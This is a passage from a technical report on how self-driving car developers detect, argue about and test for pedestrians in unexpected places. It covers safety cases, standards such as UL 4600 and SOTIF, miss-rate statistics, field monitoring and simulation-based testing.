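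Stopping distance here includes the system's delay and a safety margin. Once the channel has tracked an object reliably, it also estimates whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives. This should prevent braking for someone who is about to walk out of the car's path, but the channel then depends on a forecast again.

In a simulation, Pan and colleagues placed a cylinder at the edge of the strip, on straight roads and bends. The car never hit it when the channel used the full swept strip. With a simpler four-sided zone, the car hit it in 36.1 per cent of trials, often because it detected the cylinder too late on tight turns. The car was on course to hit the cylinder in every trial, so the test could not measure false alarms. Speeds went up to only 30 km/h (19 miles per hour), much lower than in Tempe.

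Zoox uses a similar idea in its robotaxis. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which republishes the company's text, describes a collision checker with "its own perception and algorithms" that can intervene if the main system's planned path is unsafe. A Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), adds that the checker uses raw sensor data and combines geometric methods with deep learning. The geometric methods need not have learned where objects usually are, but the deep-learning part may have. Zoox does not state in either text whether the checker and the main software share training data.

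Training the main software and its checker on the same data could greatly increase the number of hazards that both miss. Suppose the main software misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 hazard in 100,000. But if half of the main software's misses happen in settings absent from their shared training data, and the checker misses half of those hazards too, both miss about 1 in 4,000, roughly 25 times as many.

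Separate networks are therefore not enough to make two channels independent. Using different sensors, data and methods makes them more independent, but some shared weaknesses are hard to remove. For example, the Munich channel relies on the main software for the planned path, and heavy smoke can obscure both cameras and lidar.

Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because one of them had failed to recognise thick smoke in Las Vegas and had driven into the scene of an ongoing fire (The Next Web, 2026). The incident shows that a checker built to detect imminent collisions with obstacles, like Zoox's, doesn't cover other kinds of unexpected hazard. The checker itself may have worked as designed.

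### Slowing down when the software is unsure

Anomaly detection looks for signs that the software may be wrong, such as disagreement between two views of the same scene. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018) looked for cars that a detector found in one video frame but not the next, or with one of two side-by-side cameras but not the other. A second program classified which disagreements were real misses. The second program's average precision reached 0.94 out of 1 on street images from a standard collection.

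That result is strong for flickering detections, but it may not apply to misses caused by context. If a network consistently misses people in the middle of a dark road, its output doesn't change between frames, so there is no inconsistency to flag. A different type of sensor is a better check. Waymo (2021) explains that lidar can help its software recognise that a stop sign in a camera image is only a reflection or part of an advertisement. The same comparison could reveal a solid object that the camera software has missed.

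Even a very accurate hazard detector would raise many false alarms. If software checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, each car will have one about every 2.8 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 14,000 a day. Waiting for a second scan removes many of them, but a car going 40 miles per hour travels another 1.8 metres in that time.

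Needless hard braking has already led to collisions. In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test vehicles that had braked this way, one in Las Vegas and one in San Francisco, according to a chronology NHTSA published. One motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake and the other was riding between lanes, so the braking was probably not the only cause. Zoox argued that the risk was too low to count as a defect, but it recalled the software in March 2025.

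A gentler response has much smaller drawbacks. Slowing from 40 to 30 miles per hour shortens the braking distance from about 23 metres to 13. If the alarm is false and the car stays at the lower speed for 200 metres, the trip takes about four seconds longer.

Stopping completely is harder to justify, because a stopped robotaxi can block a lane or an emergency vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on the Zoox smoke recall, lists obstructing first responders as a risk alongside crashes. A car that detects smoke only after entering the scene may be in the way whether it stops or continues, so the system needs to recognise the scene early enough to stay out. Remote staff can help a stranded car choose another route, but they can also give the wrong answer, as they did in the school-bus incident in Austin.

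## What should a safety case show about hazards in unusual places?

A developer that has built these protections into a car still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to release, and give other people good reasons to agree. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control. Some vehicle regulators now require them too.

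A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car will stop for anyone crossing this road". The evidence might be 1,000 test runs in which it stopped. The argument is the reasoning for why a car that stopped in those runs is likely to stop on the real road. An assumption is anything the argument relies on without proof, such as that people will cross where the test dummies did.

Paterson and colleagues point out that a safety argument holds only while its stated assumptions hold. The contextual priors a network learns are assumptions too, but nobody writes them down, so nobody thinks to defend them in the safety case.

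### A specimen claim

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a web page from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives a short example of a safety case for avoiding pedestrians. It divides the case into two actions, "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". Both describe the car's response and assume the car has already detected the pedestrian. Uber's software in Tempe never labelled Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a case with only these two parts would not have covered the main problem. The example is not from the standard itself, so it is no surprise that it is incomplete.

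A fuller claim for the car in the opening example could read:

> Within its operational design domain, the car avoids hitting anyone on or beside the road, wherever they are and whether or not they are allowed to be there. If it cannot avoid a collision, it reduces the speed of the impact as far as it safely can.

Three sub-claims would support it. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Detection:** The car detects people early enough to stop, and misses no more than 1 in 10,000. This holds separately at crosswalks, at midblock, on shoulders and medians, in work zones and in freeway lanes. A wrong label does not count as a miss if the car still treats the object as something it must not hit.
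- **Prediction:** In each of those settings, the car's forecasts include the path the person actually takes in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters, even if the label changes on the way.
- **Response:** When a forecast with more than a stated probability puts a person in the car's path, the car slows or stops in time in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. After any contact, it stays still until it has established that nobody is underneath.

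If these are the only ways to fail, the main claim fails in at most 3 encounters in 10,000, even if the failures tend to happen together. But adding the three failure rates makes sense only if they all apply to the same setting. If the developer measured detection failures midblock but prediction failures mostly at crosswalks, the total doesn't describe either place.

The words "whether or not they are allowed to be there" will be the hardest for a developer to accept, because they extend the claim to people on freeways. The claim also needs a limit, because no car can avoid someone who runs out a metre in front of it. The response sub-claim should state how fast a person could move and how close to the car they could start, as in the speed formula for reachable sets. A good safety case also shows who chose those figures and why.

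### What the standards ask for

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but the sensors in Tempe worked. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers harm that a system causes when nothing has broken. It applies to both driver-assistance and automated driving systems.

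SOTIF traces this kind of harm to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A functional insufficiency is a gap in what the designers specified or a limit on how well the system performs, and a triggering condition is a circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes it. In Tempe, the software discarded objects' histories, which was an insufficiency, and a person pushing a bicycle across a traffic lane was a triggering condition. A published draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), also gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out.

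The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples below come from cases earlier in the report.

| | Not hazardous for this system | Hazardous for this system |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Pedestrian on a marked crosswalk by day | Flooded lane on a faster road, once Waymo had found that its cars might not stop |
| Unknown | Odd scenes that the car would handle well but has never met | Pickup on tow, backwards and at an angle, before December 2023 |

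The developer has to show that the system copes with known hazardous scenarios and that its likelihood of encountering unknown ones is "sufficiently low", as ASAM, an industry standards association, puts it in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. BSI, the British standards body, adds in *Driving safety forward* that testing should cover the operating environment well enough to discover unknown triggering conditions.

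A scenario should count as known only when the safety case lists it and links it to a test. A company's staff may know about a hazard that its software isn't designed to handle. Uber's operators regularly encountered jaywalkers and trained for them, but the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

SOTIF also needs an acceptance criterion, the level of risk at which the developer may stop. ISO's draft gives the example of using traffic statistics to derive "a reasonable level of risk of one accident per X km". A car could meet such an average and still be dangerous in one setting. The draft allows other kinds of criteria, so a developer could define a separate criterion for each setting.

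Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case without dictating its form. It requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company being assessed. According to text published by ANSI, the American standards institute, the standard does not cover a human driver's vigilance, so it would not have helped much with Ford's BlueCruise.

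Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are topics a team has to consider. Extracts in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue include "incomplete, or biased data", such as machine-learning training data, and risk contributed by people, including "pedestrians, other road users, nonroad users". These prompts are broad enough to cover a driver who has climbed out of a stranded car on a freeway, but none of the published extracts mentions such a driver. The lists are not exhaustive, and teams are expected to add items for their own operational design domain, but a team that has never thought of people on freeways may not add them.

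ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, manage training and test data throughout the data's life cycle, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard.

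The most detailed guidance on data comes from AMLAS, a method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. It builds the machine-learning part of a safety case in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The data must be complete, accurately labelled, balanced between types of object, and relevant to the place where the system will work. For verification, the method recommends that testers gather cases with "an adversarial mindset" and over-represent realistic ones that are likely to cause trouble, which would include midblock crossings at night.

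The method's example is a stop-sign detector, for which six things may vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. With three or four levels of each, there are up to 1,728 combinations, and the data are supposed to represent every viable one. The list omits location, although a stop sign can stand on a pole at a junction or be held by a road worker midblock. Adding five possible locations would raise the maximum to 8,640 combinations, which may explain why developers leave location out and why Paterson and colleagues call completeness challenging in an open world.

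AMLAS also assumes that the engineers have correctly identified the safety requirements for the whole vehicle. If their requirement covers only crosswalks, every later stage could meet its own criteria without addressing people who cross elsewhere.

### A safety argument that stops at the crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) give an example of how this can happen in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They applied an early version of the York method to a car driving by day on British roads. Their requirement for the vehicle was "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where "ego" means the car under study. To keep the example concrete, they assumed that people cross only at the crossing and that anyone more than a metre from it would not cross before the car arrived.

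The detector's requirements follow from this. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss them in no more than one video frame in five.

The 50 metres was meant to be the braking distance of a car that travels at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h every second. That car stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake. The mistake adds a safety margin, since the extra distance gives the software another 1.5 seconds, but it also illustrates why someone who didn't write an argument should check it.

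Gauerhof and colleagues then tested a detector and its data against the requirements, and both fell short. The data were public videos that Rasouli, Tsotsos and a colleague had recorded in North America and Eastern Europe for research on pedestrian behaviour. They contained no pelican crossings (a British type with signals), no fog and nobody running, and most of the pedestrians were very close to the car. The detector's average miss rate was 29 per cent. It was 8 per cent for fully visible people 100 to 200 pixels tall, but 47 per cent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, a 1.7-metre person at 50 metres appears 68 pixels tall, so the detector was likely to be weakest at the distance the requirement specified.

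So the method exposed gaps well inside the assumed setting, but the requirements offer no protection outside it. The woman in the opening example is crossing midblock. A developer could collect every picture that Gauerhof and colleagues ask for, build a detector that meets every performance figure, and still have a car that fails to detect her, because the requirements don't include pictures of people crossing outside the assumed setting.

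The assumption leaves out most of the danger, because most of the casualties in the English police data described earlier were crossing somewhere other than where it assumes people cross.

The researchers explicitly stated their assumption that people cross only at crossings, and they did not offer the safety case for use in a real car. A developer who copied it would have to either add a claim, with evidence, that another part of the system handles people who cross elsewhere, or restrict the operational design domain to roads where people cross only at crossings. Few city roads meet that condition.

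### A filter that rejected a construction worker

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Pedestrians in the simulator may cross the road anywhere and at any angle, so the system's scope includes midblock crossings. The car drives on a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. Even for a setting this limited, the case needed 34 separate documents and other items of evidence.

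SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

- The radar reports an object that the car would reach within four seconds.
- A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
- A filter compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
- A set of rules checks for impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
- If the detection survives, the car brakes at full power.

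The filter is meant to prevent needless braking. Borg and colleagues reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do nothing about a car that brakes for no reason. That reasoning is sensible for driver assistance. The filter rejected every image in which the network had mistaken a cube or pyramid for a person.

The network and the filter had learned from only three human figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. For the final check, a separate team used three new figures. The table gives the number of images in which the system missed each one, out of about 67,600 per figure.

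| Figure | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

In almost all the missed images of the child, the child was more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements. The paper lists the last row as male pedestrians, but the construction worker was the only man among the three figures. The network recognised him better than the other two. The filter then rejected many of those correct detections, presumably because nobody in the training images was dressed like him.

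All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where the safety case allows the system to miss a pedestrian in 7 per cent of images. The system passed because its overall miss rate was 3.2 per cent. The paper doesn't give a rate for the worker alone, but it can be estimated from the totals. He appeared in roughly a third of the 92,592 images taken at that range, or about 30,900, and the filter added 2,546 misses. That rate, about 8 per cent, would fail. Borg and colleagues did check the child separately against the requirements, because the child looked like the weakest case.

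The car still braked for the worker in simulated drives despite the missed images. The researchers ran four planned drives that included him and repeated each with slightly altered numbers, and the car braked in all eight. But eight drives are few, and once SMIRK rejects an object, it stays rejected, so one bad image at the wrong moment could keep the car from braking.

Construction workers are also among the people most likely to be standing in a traffic lane. Herzberg, who crossed in the dark with a bicycle, would have been outside the setting SMIRK was designed for too, and so would the woman lying under the Cruise robotaxi. A system can defensibly do nothing about an unfamiliar image when a driver is at the wheel, but a robotaxi should slow down.

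### How many encounters does it take?

Both examples show why a developer should report miss rates by setting. A simple calculation shows how much an overall rate can hide. Suppose 2 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in atypical contexts, where it misses 1 person in 100. Everywhere else it misses 1 in 10,000. In a million encounters, the result would be:

| Setting | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses |
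|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| All others | 980,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3,400 | 298 |

Atypical settings account for 2 per cent of the test data but two thirds of the misses (200 ÷ 298 = 67 per cent). Eliminating every miss in ordinary settings would cut the total by only a third. Yet a team that looks only at the overall rate has little reason to work on atypical settings, because they make up so little of its test data.

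Now suppose the developer improves the system and wants to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 in atypical settings too. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs enough encounters without a miss that this chance would be at most 5 per cent if p were exactly 1 in 10,000:

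(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

Only 1 in 50 encounters is atypical, so a developer that samples at random needs 1.5 million encounters to get 30,000 atypical ones. Seeking out atypical encounters is 50 times as efficient, which is the statistical case for the targeted tests in the next section. A single miss raises the required number of atypical encounters from 30,000 to about 47,000.

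Even a good system can fail this test by chance. One that misses 1 in 30,000 encounters, a third of the target rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. A developer should therefore plan for more encounters than the minimum and decide in advance how many misses it will accept in the larger sample. Otherwise, it may be tempted to keep testing until the system passes.

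Finding a serious weakness takes much less effort than proving there is none. A system that misses somebody in 1 of every 100 atypical encounters has a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 300. A developer has little excuse for not knowing about a miss rate that high on roads where its cars already drive.

The encounters also have to be independent. SMIRK's final check used 208,884 images, but those showing people came from only three figures, each walking through 616 scenarios. Thousands of images of the same construction worker are weak evidence of how the system would handle other people in unfamiliar clothes.

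A large robotaxi fleet passes many pedestrians. If each of 4,000 cars passes 50 an hour for ten hours a day, the fleet has two million encounters daily. Counting the misses is harder, because software that fails to detect a person doesn't record the failure. Somebody has to find the person another way, for instance by reprocessing the recording with a slower and better detector, by checking earlier frames once the car is close enough for a clear view of her, or by having people watch a random sample of the recordings.

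"Atypical" also covers many settings. Midblock crossings at night, people on freeway shoulders and people lying in the road each need their own evidence, since a system may handle one and miss another. If one of these makes up 1 encounter in 10,000, collecting 30,000 of them takes 300 million random encounters, and counting becomes impractical for cases that are rare enough.

### Koopman's long tail

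Koopman has argued since at least 2018, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, that the way surprises are distributed may limit how safe a developer can make a car by finding and fixing them. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
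| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises met in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds found | Nearly all | About 1 per cent |
| Rate after fixing them | Close to zero | Still about one per million miles |

The two cars look equally dangerous at the start and their developers do the same amount of work, but one car becomes safe while the other barely improves. If real roads resemble the right-hand column, driving a billion more miles will not help much either.

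Developers have published their own approaches to safety cases. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) separately assesses hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, rather than basing approval on a single measure. It also treats approval as a decision to revisit as the system changes. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, supports its claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe with five others: that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. "Fail-safe" and "continuously improving" are the most relevant to unexpected hazards, because they cover what the vehicle does when something goes wrong and how the company learns from it. Neither framework gives miss rates for particular settings.

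The best answer to Koopman is that surprises are not independent. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path needs no separate fixes for an overturned lorry, a fridge and a fallen tree, so one general repair could remove thousands of rows from his table. How far this works depends on the repair. After the pole collision, Waymo made a software change that was general in this way and a map change that was not.

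Waymo's incidents in freeway work zones continued after three attempts at a solution. This is weaker support for Koopman than it first appears, because closed lanes, like midblock crossings, are common on real roads, and the long tail does not excuse handling them badly. A safety case should separate common settings from events too rare to count. For common settings, it should give measured miss rates. For rare events, it should show that some general protection works even when the system does not recognise the event, and state that the remaining risk is an estimate.

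A developer can partly check which column of the table applies to it. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. After a billion miles, the estimate would be close to zero in the left-hand column and about 99 per cent in the right-hand column. The result depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. Calling every work-zone incident unique makes the tail look longer than it is, and grouping them all under "road works" makes it look shorter. A safety case that reports the estimate should therefore also publish the categories.

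### Giving each assumption a monitor

No safety case will get every assumption right before launch, so the developer needs to find out when one fails. ISO says SOTIF requires field monitoring after release. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a newer standard, ISO 5083, also calls for this. In UL 4600, Koopman and his colleagues use safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, so that a bad reading shows which claim is in doubt.

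In the safety case, the developer should list every assumption about where things occur, including those in the map, the training data and the planner's rules. Each assumption needs a monitor, and the developer should decide in advance what finding would reopen the case. The table lists monitors and findings for the assumptions behind earlier crashes and recalls.

| Assumption | Monitor in service | Finding that would reopen the case |
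|---|---|---|
| Few people cross midblock on this route | Count crossings by street and time of day | A count well above the one in the safety case |
| The car misses no more than 1 in 10,000 people midblock | Reprocess a random sample of recordings with a different detector | A miss rate that is above the limit with 95 per cent confidence |
| Nobody walks on the freeway | Log every person on foot, and the car's speed as it passed | Any case in which the car did not slow down |
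| Poles stand behind a kerb or a mapped edge | Compare lidar recordings with the map | A pole on the driveable surface that the map lacks |
| The car recognises closed lanes | Compare routes with planned closures and with recordings of cones | Any entry into a closed lane |
| Remote staff answer questions correctly | Audit a sample of answers | A wrong answer that sent a car past a stopped school bus |

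The monitor must not depend on the component it checks. If the car's own detector is used to count midblock pedestrians, the count will omit the ones it misses, and the monitor will show no problem.

A safety case should state in advance which finding would reopen it, because a company earning money from a service has a reason to call each incident isolated. The developer can reopen the case without stopping every car, by withdrawing the claim for the affected setting and keeping cars out of it until new evidence supports the claim. Waymo did roughly this when it restricted freeway driving in the spring of 2026, although it resumed freeway driving before it had solved the problem.

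A single miss can't always be enough to reopen the case. In the fleet of 4,000 cars, 40,000 of the two million daily encounters, or 2 per cent, would be atypical. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow four missed people a day. Most would come to no harm, because the car might notice them a moment later or they might never enter its path. But whoever signs the safety case should see the rate as people per day before accepting it, because 1 in 10,000 sounds strict.

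## How do developers test for hazards they rarely meet?

Developers usually start by searching their existing recordings for rare events. They replay and alter what they find, simulate scenes that nobody has recorded, and stage some scenes on a closed course. The software then drives on public roads, first with a person at the wheel and later without one. The methods used before road testing can cover thousands of cases cheaply and safely, but they test only what somebody thought to look for, and a simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. Road tests involve real pedestrians, but they rarely do anything unusual in front of a test car.

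### Searching old recordings

A fleet that has driven millions of miles has probably recorded many of the hazards its developer wants to test. Searching the recordings for them is called log mining. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo applied automatic rules to 6.39 million miles of driving and selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then kept 30 per cent of that selection, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The same method produced a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long.

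The pedestrian rules select cases where people cross while weather or an obstruction makes them hard to see, behave unexpectedly and force the car to avoid a collision, or direct unsafe behaviour at the automated car. None of these criteria covers darkness or the person's location, so a pedestrian who crosses a dark road midblock without forcing the car to react sharply may never enter the collection. A developer could find such pedestrians with one more query, for anyone on the roadway at night more than 30 metres from a mapped crosswalk.

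The rules also rely on labels that software had already attached to the recordings, so a query for pedestrians leaves out any the software missed. It is better to look for these in moments when a human driver braked for no reason the software had registered. Xu and colleagues also used Gemini, Google's large AI model, to search for particular rare objects, but somebody still had to choose which objects to search for.

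Researchers use the dataset to test models that plan a path from camera images, a simple route instruction and the car's recent motion. Human raters scored three possible paths per clip from 0 to 10. A plan close to one of these paths gets that path's score, but a plan far from all of them still gets 4. The best model that Xu and colleagues describe in detail averaged 7.99. A model that scored 10 in two thirds of the clips and turned the wrong way in the rest, scoring 4, would average 8, so the average is a poor measure of how often a model makes dangerous mistakes.

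### Replaying a recording and changing it

The simplest test runs new software on old sensor data and checks whether it detects what was there. The data is realistic because it was recorded on the road. Aurora takes most of its perception tests from real driving, according to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). When one of its driverless lorries encounters debris, for example, specialists label the debris in the recording, and engineers check whether later versions of the software detect it.

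Replaying a recorded drive stops working once the new software drives differently from the old. If it brakes a second earlier, the car should be several metres further back, and the recorded images no longer match its position. A simulator then has to generate the view from the new position and model how other road users react. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over, to estimate whether the car would have hit something.

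Simulation also lets engineers change the scene. Suppose a robotaxi recorded a man in a light coat walking across a marked crosswalk on a sunny afternoon, and its developer wants to turn this into a set of midblock tests. Engineers could vary five things:

| What changes | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Position | On the crosswalk, or 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 metres from it | 6 |
| Walking speed | 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 or 3.5 m/s | 4 |
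| Lighting | Day, dusk, night with street lights, night without | 4 |
| Clothing | Light coat, dark coat, shorts, work clothes, reflective jacket | 5 |
| What hides him at first | Nothing, a parked car, a van, a queue of traffic | 4 |

That makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,920 versions. Adding five speeds for the car, two sides of the road he could start from and ten moments at which he could step out brings the total to 192,000. If each version lasts 20 seconds and the simulator runs in real time, one computer needs about 44 days and 1,000 computers need about an hour. On a test track, at ten minutes each, the same tests would take more than three and a half years of driving day and night.

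The man's movement is harder to change than his coat. He walked straight across because he was on a crosswalk and probably expected the car to stop. People crossing midblock may wait for a gap, pause at the centre line or run. If engineers move him 100 metres up the road but keep his recorded path, he will still move like someone on a crosswalk, so the scene is a poor test of whether the software can predict midblock crossings. Recordings of people who crossed midblock would be a better source for his movement.

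The crosswalk versions should stay in the set because they allow a direct comparison that most published experiments lack. The man, his clothes, the light and his distance from the car stay the same, and only the place changes. If the software detected him too late in 2 of 1,000 runs on the crosswalk and 12 of 1,000 midblock, the place or its background would account for most of the late detections midblock.

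### Which of the 192,000 tests to run

Engineers call this growth "parameter explosion". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo's engineers use judgement to deal with it. They divide hazards into types, choose representative cases of each, and vary only what they expect to matter. For example, if a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, they see little point in testing the same scene on roads with two, three, four and five lanes.

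Leaving out variations that engineers expect not to matter is sensible for lane counts, but an engineer who expects clothing not to matter would leave out the construction worker that SMIRK, the simulated braking system, often filtered out. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every appearance of an object could multiply the number of scenarios by hundreds or thousands. Waymo instead tests separately whether its perception system recognises different types of road user, and assumes that the collision tests would give similar results for other versions of the same object.

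A more mechanical method is pairwise testing, which chooses runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For the five factors in the table, this takes 30 runs instead of 1,920. At least one run would put the pedestrian 100 metres from the crosswalk on an unlit night, and at least one would have the pedestrian wear a dark coat on an unlit night, but perhaps none would combine all three. Position, lighting and clothing have 120 combinations, and 30 runs can cover at most a quarter of them, so they could miss a case like that of Elaine Herzberg, who was midblock, in the dark and wearing dark clothes.

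In an adaptive search, developers use the results so far to choose the next test. Suppose they want to know how close the car can be when the man appears from behind the van and still stop in time. If the car stops in time from 32 metres, they can test 16 metres next, and if it fails there, they can test 24. By halving the range each time, they can find the limit to within a metre in six runs, instead of the 64 needed to test every metre from 1 to 64.

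This works only if failures have a clear boundary, as they do when the cause is braking distance. Perception failures can be more scattered, and a search that halves the range could easily skip a blind spot like those Mütze and colleagues found. A more careful search would also spread some runs at random across the range, then concentrate on where the car failed or nearly failed.

Kusano and colleagues accept that adaptive search is useful for finding new kinds of failure, but Waymo doesn't use it for these tests. If each software version faces different scenarios, the company can't easily tell whether the new version is better than the last. That is a good reason to keep a fixed set, but a developer can also search each new version for failures and add what it finds to that set. Waymo does add scenarios that it discovers through other simulations.

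### Waymo's 13,000 scenarios

Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested the software in more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Of these, 48 per cent involved pedestrians or cyclists. In one series, a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. The engineers varied whether this happened midblock or at an intersection crosswalk, whether one person or a group crossed, and whether the car was turning. In another scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

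Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups. In each group, its software had to cause no more collisions or serious injuries than a model of an attentive human driver, and Kusano and colleagues report that it met this standard. Because each group is scored separately, good results with cars can't offset bad results with pedestrians. But the groups are defined by the type of conflict and road user, so midblock and crosswalk crossings may share a group.

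Waymo's choice of scenarios also leaves a gap in testing for hazards in unusual places. The company saw no need for many scenarios in which the model driver would easily avoid a crash, because they do little to distinguish good reactions from bad ones. The Tempe crash was probably one of these, since the software had enough time to react but misinterpreted what it had detected. Waymo relies on other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated driving based on old recordings, to catch such failures.

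These tests are not designed to measure needless braking either. The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and the method does not estimate whether following traffic would hit a car that stops suddenly. Software that often brakes when it doesn't need to could therefore do well. Waymo checks for unnecessary stops and slowing separately before a release.

Developers have to interpret even clear scores. In one group of simulated pedestrian crossings, a new version of Waymo's driving system had more collisions than the previous version, even though it braked earlier and harder. The previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians. Waymo accepted the new version without further testing because it still met the standard and the company considered its behaviour more cautious. That may well have been right, but a developer that explains away a worse result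 could do the same with a real problem.

### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Developers have begun to generate scenes with world models, large networks that learn from video how a scene looks and changes. Waymo (2026) describes one that produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in text, edit the position and behaviour of road users, or change the car's route. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

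Waymo's published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Most of these, like many road benchmarks, test strange things rather than familiar things in unusual places. A broken-down lorry that faces the wrong way and blocks the road is closer to the second kind. For testing midblock crossings, being able to place an ordinary person anywhere in the scene is probably more useful than being able to create unusual objects such as an elephant.

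The British developer Wayve describes its own model in a technical report, *GAIA-2* (2025). The model generates matching video for several cameras in British, American and German settings. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve designed the next version, GAIA-3, specifically for testing. GAIA-3 can turn a scene into a dangerous "what if" version and repeat it with different lighting or on vehicles with different cameras.

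World models learn from recordings in which people are mostly on sidewalks and crosswalks, so they may draw a person in a dark traffic lane less accurately, or make that person walk back to the kerb. Generated scenes could therefore be least reliable in the situations where developers have the fewest real recordings to check them against.

### Is a simulated pedestrian as hard to see as a real one?

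A simulated person may have a cleaner outline than a real one, or stand out more from a dark background, which makes detection too easy. Unfamiliar textures can make it too hard. These differences probably help explain why training on synthetic pictures alone worked worse in *Expecting the Unexpected* than training on a few hundred real ones.

Waymo reduces the problem by building most of its simulated collision scenarios from real sensor data recorded on a test track. It also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software and compares the results with the simulation. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator meets their cautious standard, which has two conditions. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, meaning it has not slowed down more.

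That is useful evidence about braking, but much weaker evidence about detection. Seventy scenarios are about half a per cent of 13,000, and the track tests use soft mannequins because the car may hit them. Agreement between the simulator and the track therefore doesn't show that either is like encountering a real person on a dark road. The collision totals can also match even if the simulator misses one collision that happened on the track and adds another that did not.

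There is even less evidence for generated scenes. Waymo's description of its world model gives no figures comparing the model with real driving. James reports Wayve's claims that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving results and that the company now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. He doesn't say how close the match is. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to check whether such models are good enough for safety testing. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

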